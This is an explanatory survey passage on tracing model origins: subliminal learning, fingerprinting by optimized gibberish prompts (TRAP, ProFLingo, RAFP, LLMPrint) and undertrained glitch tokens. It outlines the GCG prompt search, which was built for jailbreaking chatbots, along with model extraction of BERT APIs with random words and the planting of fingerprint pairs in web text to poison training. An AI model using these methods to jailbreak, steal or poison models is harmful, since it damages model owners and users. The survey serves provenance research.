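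This is consistent with the failure of Li, Ying and colleagues' student that started from different initial weights, presumably because the new seed changed its output weights along with all the others. It also limits what a successful transfer would show about a model's origin. In these small networks, success suggests that the two models share output weights, but a developer could copy those and train all the other layers from scratch.

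### The language-model version

A language model has no spare outputs and uses the same vocabulary scores to write numbers and to name owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the transfer of preferences between language models to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in one direction when added to its internal activations. They repeated the owl experiment with a teacher whose system prompt told it to love cats. The prompt shifted the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector, and fine-tuning gave the student a similar one. Cancelling the student's vector removed more than half of its new preference. Preferences for animals whose vectors could not change the model's stated favorite also did not transfer through numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh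 and colleagues (2026) found a similar constant shift in a model that handles both images and text.

This account does not extend to the digit networks. When Blank and colleagues let the digit student adjust only its biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input, accuracy stayed near 10%. Such constants can make a language model name cats in reply to every question about animals, but telling a 3 from an 8 requires different responses to different inputs. Blank and colleagues also got the language-model effect only with LoRA and with optimizers that scale the step for each weight separately, whereas the digit networks learn with plain gradient descent.

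Until recently, most evidence suggested that the language-model effect also required the teacher and student to share a common ancestor. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a reason. If the teacher behaves essentially like a random network when it writes its numbers, only a student with nearly the same internal structure can connect the patterns in them to a preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the requirement directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They fine-tuned students on numbers from a teacher that favored some animal and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

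| Family | What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights, but not training corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
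| OLMo | Training corpus, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's animal. It is by far the largest when teacher and student are the same model, but some gain remains even when they share no initial weights, data order or corpus. Among the OLMo models, sharing a corpus raised the gain more than sharing initial weights.

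Part of the explanation is that some of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number, which any model can pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. The draws still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

A common origin no longer gave a consistent advantage when the student trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its numbers. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them the teacher built from a different base model was more effective than one built from the student's own. Much of this may be ordinary imitation, since a teacher that favors bears also gives bear-related words a higher probability, which the student can copy directly. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens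 and excluded the animal names, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

### Why nobody uses this to test ancestry

An examiner might test a suspect model's ancestry by collecting its outputs on noise, training a copy of each candidate ancestor to imitate them, and seeing which copy acquires the suspect's abilities. No one appears to have published such a test, and the experiments suggest several reasons why it would be hard to build.

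The examiner would need every candidate's weights and, to follow the digit experiment, the suspect's numerical outputs. The examiner would also need to know what ability or preference to look for, and to train several students and controls for each candidate, because results vary so much from seed to seed. A failed transfer would be weak evidence against descent, because a true descendant may have moved too far from its ancestor. Tang and colleagues also found that some checkpoints saved during a model's training transmit a preference well but acquire one badly, and swapping which model is the teacher and which the student can change the result considerably. A successful transfer would not be conclusive either, since unrelated language models pass on preferences too. Someone with both models' weights could instead run SeedPrints, which requires no training.

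The digit experiment shows that a network's outputs on noise contain recoverable information about what it has learned. In this experiment, another network can recover that information mainly if it shares the first network's initial weights, or at least its output weights.

### Copying a classifier with random words

Researchers trained networks on nonsense before the term "subliminal learning" existed. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, used this method to steal models. Their targets were classifiers and question-answering systems built by fine-tuning BERT, a language model whose weights Google had released. The attacker sent the target random sequences of words, recorded its answers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT on the sequences and answers.

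The target classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.1% accuracy, and the copy reached 90.1% for an estimated $62 in queries. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 76.3% against the target's 85.8%. Purely random inputs were not enough for this task, so the attacker made the two nonsense sentences in each pair share most of their words. On a set of yes-or-no questions, training on random words failed.

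The copy in this attack learns to imitate the outputs used for the task, so its success is less surprising than that of a student that learns to recognize digits from meaningless outputs. It also starts from the same public BERT weights as the target. In the side experiment most relevant to questions of origin, Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models that differed only in their seed. On real questions, the models' answers overlapped by 90.4 on F1, a measure of shared words that runs to 100, but on random words they overlapped by only 41.2. Nonsense can thus distinguish models that are hard to tell apart on real questions. But all five models descended from BERT, so different answers to nonsense don't prove that models have separate origins.

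### When networks fall back on a constant

Krishna and colleagues mention that earlier attempts to copy deeper networks using noise as input failed because a single class dominated the answers. If a network gives much the same response to all noise, a student seems to have little to learn from it.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to drift towards a constant, usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of ten digits would drift towards 10% for each. The likely cause is that an unfamiliar input fits the patterns in the weight matrices poorly, so its signal shrinks from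 layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every input, determine most of the output.

The tendency that Kang and colleagues describe has exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. Random words can be another, as one of Krishna and colleagues' BERT models labelled a pair of nonsense sentences a contradiction with 99.89% confidence. But subliminal learning doesn't depend on exceptions, because a nearly constant response still varies a little. For example, an auxiliary output might be 0.412 on one noise image and 0.407 on another. The difference is negligible for most purposes, but a student trained on the exact numbers can fit it, and such differences add up over tens of thousands of images. Li, Ying and colleagues' results support this reading, since the student learned little or nothing from images of a single uniform value. The auxiliary outputs are also a special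 case, because no training pushes them towards a best guess.

The constant is weak evidence of ancestry. Two developers who independently train classifiers on the same labels should end up with similar constants, because the class frequencies are the same. Evidence of a common origin has to come from the variation around the constant. SeedPrints looks in the same variation for token preferences that come from a model's random seed.

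## Optimized gibberish prompts that a model's descendants answer alike

A developer who suspects that a rival's chatbot runs on a copied model usually sees only the chatbot's text, and so cannot run a test like SeedPrints. But the developer can use the original model's weights to find a nonsensical prompt that the model gives a peculiar reply to. If the chatbot gives the same reply, it may well descend from the original. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) calls such tests semi-black-box, because they need the original model's weights but only text from the suspect.

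RAFP is a test of this kind, designed to keep working after someone has fine-tuned the copy. Tsai and colleagues first posted it in May 2025 under the name RoFL. It builds on two methods from 2024, TRAP and ProFLingo, and all three use much the same search to find their prompts.

### Searching for a prompt token by token

Suppose an owner wants a prompt of 32 tokens that makes a model give a certain reply. The owner starts with 32 arbitrary tokens and measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply, so a lower loss means the reply is more likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace one of the 32 tokens, too many to try at every step.

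To narrow the choice, the search uses the gradient. One backward pass through the model estimates how much replacing the token at each position with any other token in the vocabulary would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large one. The search therefore runs the model on a random sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new prompt. After a few hundred rounds, the prompt usually works and looks like gibberish. This procedure is called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and its inventors used it for jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse.

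### TRAP and the identity of one exact model

Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024), in *TRAP*, used the search to identify models. They start with an instruction such as "Write a random string composed of 4 digits" and look for a suffix that makes one particular model answer with a number they chose beforehand. Asking for a random number keeps false positives down, since another model has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the same four digits by luck.

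On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the suffixes produced the chosen number in 99.3% of answers when it had three digits, 95.2% when it had four and 76.8% when it had five. The corresponding false positive rates were 0.83%, 0.20% and 0.001%. At first, the search tended to put hints of the number into the suffix. One suffix containing "forty sevenones Those XIII digits" made a different model answer 4713. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 words connected with numbers, which reduced how often other models gave the four-digit numbers chosen for Llama 2 from 3.82% to 0.13%.

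TRAP is better at showing a customer which model a service runs than at showing an owner whether a model descends from theirs. A suffix that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never worked on the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Guanaco 7B and Vicuna 7B both descend from Meta's first Llama model, yet suffixes made to draw a four-digit number from either one drew it from other models no more often than chance. A match is therefore good evidence that a service runs that exact model, but the lack of a match is poor evidence against descent. Some system prompts also stopped the suffixes from working on the model they were made for.

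### ProFLingo and wrong answers to easy questions

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *ProFLingo* to test whether a suspect model descends from an owner's model. They searched for 32-token prefixes that make the owner's model answer an easy question wrongly, for example by replying that the sun rises in the north. A prefix that hinted at "north" might mislead any model, so they banned the wrong answer's keyword and used only tokens that are word fragments. They also ran the search on two prompt templates at once, because an owner doesn't know which template a suspect uses. Each prefix took about an hour and a half to find on one graphics processor, and a full set had 50.

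With the prefixes for Llama 2 7B, eight public fine-tunes of that model gave the planned wrong answer to 18% to 58% of the questions, while eight unrelated models did so for at most 4%. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 14% to 32% for descendants and at most 4% for the others. The gap is clear, but the descendants had lost much of the original's behavior. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 themselves, with settings chosen to change it a lot, the rate dropped from 96% to 62% after 800 examples. It then fell more slowly, to a low of 24% in a run of 240,000 examples.

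Two of Jin and colleagues' results make match rates harder to interpret. Mistral 7B v0.2 gave the wrong answers that the prompts were optimized to elicit from its predecessor, v0.1, 70% of the time, more than twice the rate of any fine-tune. Jin and colleagues treat v0.2 as a separately trained relative and attribute the match to similar data and training, but a match would also be expected if Mistral had simply continued training v0.1. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, gave Llama 2's wrong answers only 6% of the time, hardly more often than an unrelated model. Jin and colleagues call it related rather than derived because its further training was so extensive.

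### How RAFP builds its prompts

TRAP and ProFLingo choose a reply and then force the model towards it, whereas RAFP starts from a reply the model already gives.

1. The owner fills the first part of the prompt with tokens picked uniformly at random. The model supplies the rest, but at each position the owner picks from the tokens with the lowest probabilities instead of the highest. In Tsai and colleagues' version the prompt has 32 tokens, and the pool of unlikely tokens has 2,000.
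2. The owner runs the model on this prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and records the reply, about nine tokens long.
3. The owner keeps the reply fixed and uses GCG to adjust the prompt until the reply becomes as probable as possible.
4. The owner checks that unrelated models do not give the same reply.

The prompt and reply together are one fingerprint. For the third step, the owner can include several versions of the model in the search and maximize

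Σ_M Σ_h log p_M(y | h, x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the recorded reply, and p_M(y | h, x) is the probability that model M gives this reply under system prompt h. The sums run over the original model, one or two of the owner's fine-tunes of it, and a set of system prompts. The logarithm heavily penalizes a prompt that fails with any one of these models or system prompts. A prompt that gets the reply with probability 0.99 from the original and 0.01 from a fine-tune scores −4.6. A prompt that gets it with probability 0.6 from both scores −1.0, so it ranks higher even though it gets the reply less often from the original.

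Tsai and colleagues also changed when the search stops. Ordinary GCG ends as soon as the prompt works once, which may leave a prompt that only just works. RAFP continues until the prompt has succeeded 20 times.

### Hashes published in advance

A working prompt does not prove ownership, because anyone who downloads an open model, including a thief who wants to pose as its author, can run the same search and find valid fingerprints. The owner therefore has to show that they had a fingerprint before anyone else could have made one.

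A model's owner can prove that a fingerprint existed by a certain date without revealing it then. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the number or to find a second text with the same number. Before releasing the model, the owner computes the hash of each fingerprint and publishes the hashes where nobody can alter or backdate them, such as a public blockchain. If a suspicious service appears later, the owner first tests it with a new fingerprint, because using one whose hash was published would show its prompt to the suspected thief, who could train the model to answer it differently. The owner reveals an old fingerprint only if the new one matches. Anybody can then compute the old fingerprint's hash, compare it with the dated record, and try the prompt on the suspected service.

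The date proves only who committed first. An employee with early access to the weights could publish hashes before the owner does. An outsider could plant a prompt and reply on web pages, commit to the pair, and wait for a developer to train on those pages. Tsai and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning a model on one planted pair until it gave the reply reliably. Longer fingerprints took more training steps, but even 54-token ones took fairly few.

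A dishonest claimant might also commit to a prompt that many unrelated models answer alike, and later accuse any of their makers. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false claim attack. Hashing does not prevent it, so RAFP's verifier has to repeat the check on unrelated models. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) binds prompts to their replies cryptographically, which restricts what a claimant can choose. That suits a method that trains the replies into the model, but in RAFP the model's existing weights determine the reply, so a hash cannot dictate it.

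Tsai and colleagues put the chance of guessing a valid reply without access to the model at 1 in 2,000⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. This figure assumes that each of nine tokens is an independent and equally likely choice among 2,000, but language models don't choose tokens that way, even when replying to gibberish. A forger is also more likely to have the model's weights, and so wouldn't have to guess.

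### Does fine-tuning leave rare prompts alone?

RAFP depends on the idea that fine-tuning on ordinary text barely changes a model's replies to very improbable prompts. Tsai and colleagues support it with a lemma about a single training step. One part of their bound covers the few training examples that are themselves improbable, and the other covers the chance that ordinary examples disturb the fingerprint. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average strays from its expected value, the bound comes to

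|Δ log p(y | x)| ≤ η G² ( ρ(τ) + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) )

The left side is the size of the change in the log-probability of the reply y to the prompt x. On the right, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and G is an upper limit on any example's gradient length. A text counts as rare if its probability is below the cutoff τ, and ρ(τ) is the share of rare texts in the fine-tuning data. The step uses n examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

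The formula follows from how a training step works. Each example's effect on the fingerprint is the inner product of its gradient with the fingerprint's gradient, which cannot exceed G². Rare examples could all shift the fingerprint the same way, so they contribute up to ρ(τ)G². The effects of ordinary examples are supposed to cancel out on average, which leaves only the random imbalance in a batch of n.

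With a learning rate of 0.00001, a gradient limit of 100, a rare share of 0.001, 128 examples and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ηG² is 0.1 and the square root is 0.240. The bound for one step is then 0.1 × 0.241, or about 0.024 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A change of that size alters a probability by about 2.4%. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 24 nats, enough for a reply that was almost certain to fall below one chance in ten billion. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned at twice this learning rate, which doubles the bound for each step.

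The rarity of the prompt also has little effect on this calculation. The term with ρ(τ) contributes 0.0001 of the 0.024, and nearly all the rest comes from the assumption that ordinary examples cancel. If they did cancel at every step, regardless of earlier steps, the imbalances would also partly cancel over time, and the total after 1,000 steps would stay below about 0.9 nats with 95% confidence. That would be a useful guarantee, because the reply would lose at most a little over half its probability.

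But this cancellation is asserted in the proof without being listed among the assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt it. Fine-tuning works because the gradients of its examples align. If every example teaches a model to reply in Japanese or to open with a courteous phrase, the change may spread to its replies to gibberish, which uses the same chat template. Suppose that the average inner product is 5% of its maximum rather than zero, in the direction that hurts the fingerprint. Each step then lowers the log-probability of the fingerprint reply by 0.005 nats, and 1,000 steps lower it by 5, which reduces the probability of a near-certain reply to less than 1%. Far weaker alignment between gradients can matter, as it did in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiments.

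The lemma is therefore not enough to establish the claim, and the case for RAFP rests on its experiments. The idea could still be right, since the limit of 100 is a worst case that real gradients may rarely approach.

### How many fingerprints survive

Tsai and colleagues tested RAFP on Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets of instructions, code or conversations, with three passes through each. For three of the four models, every fingerprint still worked on every fine-tune. For Llama 2 13B, the success rate averaged 92% across the five fine-tunes, or 93% in the reported average, which includes the unmodified model. Fingerprints made using plain GCG with a preset reply had success rates of 23% to 63%.

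Most of this improvement did not require including fine-tuned models in the search. When Tsai and colleagues ran the search on the original model alone, the averages were already between 80% and 97%. Including fine-tuned models mattered more when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets in succession. Fingerprints from the original model alone fell to 62.5%, while those from searches that also used one or two models fine-tuned on other datasets stayed at 100%.

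Tsai and colleagues ran a harder test on models that other people had made from Llama 2 7B. They gave each model its developer's recommended system prompt and ran ten of ProFLingo's questions for comparison.

| Public derivative of Llama 2 7B | ProFLingo | RAFP, search on the original only | RAFP, search with fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chinese chat model | 40% | 0% | 80% |
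| Japanese model (ELYZA) | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Spanish model | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Meditron (medical) | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Orca 2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Llama 2 DPO v0.1 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Llama 2 DPO Full | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The full version of RAFP got at least one match from all nine models, but on average only 60% of the fingerprints worked. Without fine-tunes in the search, it missed five of the nine. The fine-tunes made for the paper were evidently milder than the fine-tuning developers do. Meditron, which had long further training, kept the fewest fingerprints. It kept more of ProFLingo's prompts, which contain a plain English question, and this is some evidence against the view that the rarest prompts last longest. However, the RAFP rates in the last column are all multiples of 20%, which would fit five fingerprints as well as ten, so Meditron's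 result may be a single match.

RAFP counts a model as identified after a single match, so its false positive rate is critical. Tsai and colleagues found no matches on five unrelated models. But a test that wrongly matched one unrelated model in five would still find no matches among five about a third of the time. At 95% confidence, their result rules out only false positive rates above 45%. To rule out rates above 1%, they would have needed about 300 unrelated models without a match. None of the five was a model that Meta had trained alongside Llama 2, and ProFLingo is most likely to go wrong on models related in that way.

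A later version of Mistral 7B, one of the five, gave none of Llama 2's replies, and this does favor RAFP. Prompts built from unlikely tokens could easily have been rare for both Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, since the overlap that Tsai and colleagues report implies that the two models share about 1,200 of their 2,000 least likely tokens.

The comparison with ProFLingo is less favorable to RAFP than it first appears. Tsai and colleagues count ProFLingo as having failed on two of the unrelated models because each gave one planned wrong answer out of ten. But Jin and colleagues never proposed identifying a derivative from a single answer. They compare a suspect's rate of planned wrong answers with the rates of unrelated models. All nine derivatives have rates of 20% or more, above the highest unrelated rate of 10%.

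When the prompt template changed, 70% to 100% of RAFP's prompts still worked, and they also worked at temperatures up to about 0.7. They did much worse when Tsai and colleagues stored each of the model's weights in only 4 bits, which also made the model less capable. An operator can block most of the prompts by rejecting improbable inputs.

### What later tests found

TRAP has had the most outside testing, and the results vary widely. In the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, it missed most of the derivatives. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, tested it on modified versions of three standard models and got an AUC of 0.78 to 0.88, with 51% to 74% of derivatives detected at a 3% false positive rate. At that rate, it detected more derivatives of each model than the other established text-only methods did. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt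 Injection* reports much worse results for fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, with 59.6% of true derivatives detected but half of the unrelated models also flagged. If a match required reproducing a particular four-digit number, as in TRAP's own decision rule, chance could not produce so many false positives, so that study presumably used a different rule. All three studies used TRAP to detect derivatives, but Gubri and colleagues designed it to confirm an exact model.

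*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* also introduces LLMPrint, in which each prompt only has to make the model slightly favor one token over another. The owner picks about 300 pairs of tokens and, for each pair, uses GCG to find a suffix to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" that produces this preference in the first token of the reply. The narrow margin makes the preference specific to the model. The search also keeps every other token improbable, so that fine-tuning is less likely to make a third token the most probable. If the suspect model returns only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and notes which token of the pair comes up more often. The suspect counts as a derivative if its preferences agree with the original's clearly more often than those of unrelated models do.

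Across five original models and about 700 variants, LLMPrint detected between 81% and 98% of the derivatives from text alone, and its false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. This is much better evidence than zero false positives out of five, but the unrelated models in each test all came from only four other originals. Variants of one original probably answer alike, so hundreds of them amount to far fewer independent trials. The test also needs 30,000 queries per suspect model, which is expensive on a paid service.

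Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, may be a problem for the older approach. Yang and colleagues left TRAP out of their tests on three such models because its search for a suffix did not converge. LLMPrint worked on reasoning models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, probably because it needs to control only the first token. RAFP needs a whole reply of several tokens, and Tsai and colleagues tested it only on non-reasoning Llama and Mistral models.

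## Tokens that a model almost never saw in training

TRAP and RAFP use improbable sequences of ordinary tokens. An examiner can also send a single token from the model's vocabulary that almost never appeared in its training text. Researchers call these undertrained or glitch tokens. Many models cannot repeat them on request, and a model's particular failures give clues about its tokenizer and training text.

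### How such tokens get into a vocabulary

Developers usually build the tokenizer before the model, and on a smaller body of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The numbering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens shows the order of the merges. For example, "reportprint" is number 30,897, "embedreportprint" is 30,898 and "cloneembedreportprint" is 30,899.

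A string therefore becomes a token if it is frequent in the tokenizer's training text, even if the model's training text hardly contains it. A single document can repeat a string often enough for this to happen. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces some odd tokens of the programming model StarCoder2 to their source, which was possible because the model's developers had published the tokenizer's training text. Several long tokens came from one file that repeated a run of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

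BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. The token " TheNitrome" is in GPT-2's vocabulary because BPE used it to build " TheNitromeFan", a username. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full username occurs, so the shorter one may never appear in a model's training input.

### Why a model can neither read nor write them

Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text. The vector of a token that never occurs stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay. Either way, the layers above have not been trained to process that vector.

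On the output side, training actively suppresses the token. For each prediction, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the logit zᵢ is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives token i, and yᵢ is 1 if that token is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a token that is never correct, the gradient is always positive, so every step lowers the token's logit by moving its column in the output matrix away from the final vectors that the model typically produces. To repeat such a token when a user asks, the model has to recognize a token it never learned, then output it even though training pushed its logit down.

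Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, discovered the effect by accident while grouping the tokens of GPT models by the similarity of their vectors. The same strange strings repeatedly appeared near the groups' centers. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", apparently a Reddit username. When asked to repeat it, ChatGPT wrote "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then tested ChatGPT on the few thousand that the first model failed to repeat. ChatGPT had trouble with 374. About 241 of these caused only minor errors, often because they were parts of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT completed "ignty" to "sovereignty". The models responded to the other 133 or so with evasions, insults or nonsense. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included online shops' back-end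 data, forum threads and game logs that OpenAI left out of the model's training text.

### Finding them in the weights

Land and Bartolo developed a way to find undertrained tokens without asking a model about its whole vocabulary.

1. The examiner sets aside tokens that no text can produce and tokens that stand for only part of a character.
2. The examiner gives each remaining token a score from the weights. If the model has separate input and output matrices, as most do, the score is the length of the token's input vector, and a short vector suggests little training.
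3. Some models use one matrix for both purposes. For these the examiner averages the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measures how closely each token's vector aligns with the average. This works because training pushes all unused tokens in much the same direction.
4. The examiner takes the most suspicious 2% and prompts the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

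For the alignment test, with eᵢ for the token's vector and u for the average of the unused ones, the score is the cosine distance

Cᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

The developers of the OLMo models publish their training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare the scores with how often each token occurred. The scores correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, they confirmed 191 as undertrained, 175 of which they had already found among the 993 most suspicious tokens.

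Across the models they tested, undertrained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens prompted | Confirmed as undertrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 | 639 | 20 |
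| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's cl100k, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's cl100k, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |

The GPT-NeoX rows show most clearly that more tokens fail when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the Pile, the same public collection of text they trained the model on, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo's developers adopted that tokenizer but trained on different text, and 178 failed. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed failure in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. Other factors matter too, since Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but 2B had 3,161 confirmed failures and 7B had only 800.

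### What a vocabulary shows about the text behind it

Anyone can read a published vocabulary, and an odd entry is direct evidence of what the tokenizer's training text contained. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses this evidence to test whether that text included a particular dataset. The best evidence is a token that is common in the dataset but rare everywhere else, because BPE would be very unlikely to create it without that dataset. The test measures how much of the dataset the target tokenizer encodes with such tokens, and compares the result with those of tokenizers built for comparison by the same procedure.

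The vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o is a well-known example. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label its long Chinese tokens, and the experts marked 773 as pornography, gambling or other unwanted material. GPT-4o could repeat only 54.2% of these, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4-turbo, whose older tokenizer lacks these tokens, repeated all of the same strings, so the difficulty comes from the tokens rather than the subject matter.

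Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of this material OpenAI had used. BPE creates tokens in roughly descending order of frequency, so a token's number roughly indicates how common it was. They fitted this relationship on public datasets and estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. They call this speculation. A token's number reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, so the estimate applies to the model only if its own training text was similar. Undertrained tokens are a sign that the two texts may have differed.

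### What the gpt-oss weights reveal

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with open weights. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, describes the training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, searched the weights for more detail about that data. GPT-5's weights are secret, but it has essentially the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so researchers can try suspicious tokens from gpt-oss on GPT-5.

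Finke first measured the length of every token's input vector. About 936 tokens had vectors with lengths of around 2, compared with more than 200 for the longest. Nearly all of these were reserved tokens or bytes that rarely or never appear in valid text, so they probably never occurred in training. Surprisingly, the tokens outside the Latin alphabet with the longest vectors included phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, along with words in Abkhaz and other less common languages.

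Finke then asked five OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and name their language, repeating the question four times for each token. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 of the 49 tokens in the published results and wrong every time for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the phrases were not unusually hard to translate.

Finke concludes from the correct answers that these strings were in GPT-5's training data. This is reasonable, because the tokenizer turns the whole phrase into one token, and a model that had never seen the token could not work out its meaning from the characters. But the answers don't show that OpenAI trained on adult websites, since, as Finke points out, the phrases also appear on GitHub, in spam and in moderators' blocklists. Phrases with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers (rank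 correlation 0.448). Finke treats this as weak evidence that GitHub was a source, since a phrase that is common on GitHub may be common everywhere.

The wrong answers are harder to interpret. Finke infers from them that the strings were probably absent from training. Zhang and colleagues propose that such tokens were common in pretraining, often next to one another on spam pages, but absent from the later stages that teach a model to answer questions. The long vectors are evidence against complete absence, because weight decay should have shrunk the vector of an unused token, but Finke has no firm explanation for their length. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes unwanted vocabulary in a small Qwen model that left a strong trace in the output matrix, apparently because it occurred too often in training, so a strange token is not necessarily undertrained.

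Finke also suggests using the short vectors to estimate how long OpenAI trained the model. If weight decay alone acts on a vector of starting length n₀, its length after t steps is

n = n₀ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the vector would keep about 5% of its length after 100,000 steps. An outsider would have to know or guess all three starting values. One reader of the analysis also objected that the formula assumes a particular kind of weight decay and separate input and output matrices, and that vector length reflects too many influences to be conclusive.

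### Anonymous models and their tokenizers

Developers sometimes test a new model in public without putting their name on it. In April 2025, a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. The blog post *Unmasking Quasar Alpha Million Token Mystery* listed several clues that it came from OpenAI, including a mistake with Chinese text that matched a known fault of OpenAI's tokenizer. The identifiers attached to the model's replies and its format for calling software tools also matched OpenAI's. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that the model was a test version of GPT-4.1.

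A better-documented identification, from August 2026, used the tokenizer but not undertrained tokens. Commercial services usually report how many tokens a request contained, because they charge by the token. Two tokenizers may split a Thai sentence or a row of emoji into different numbers of tokens, so a few counts can distinguish them. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, the research firm CTGT sent 11 strings to an anonymous model named Ox Alpha, and all 11 counts matched the tokenizer of the GLM-5 series from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model also returned an error message typical of GLM models on Z.ai's own servers. Two days later, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was a GLM model.

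### Copied tokenizers

Ox Alpha's token counts could not have identified its maker by themselves, because developers often use another company's tokenizer without using its weights. Llama 3 and Qwen both extend OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, and the inherited token "_ForCanBeConverted" (the underscore stands for a space) is undertrained in both. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also failed on many tokens in that vocabulary. Treating failure on "_ForCanBeConverted" as proof of descent from GPT-4 would therefore misidentify Meta's and Alibaba's models as descendants of GPT-4.

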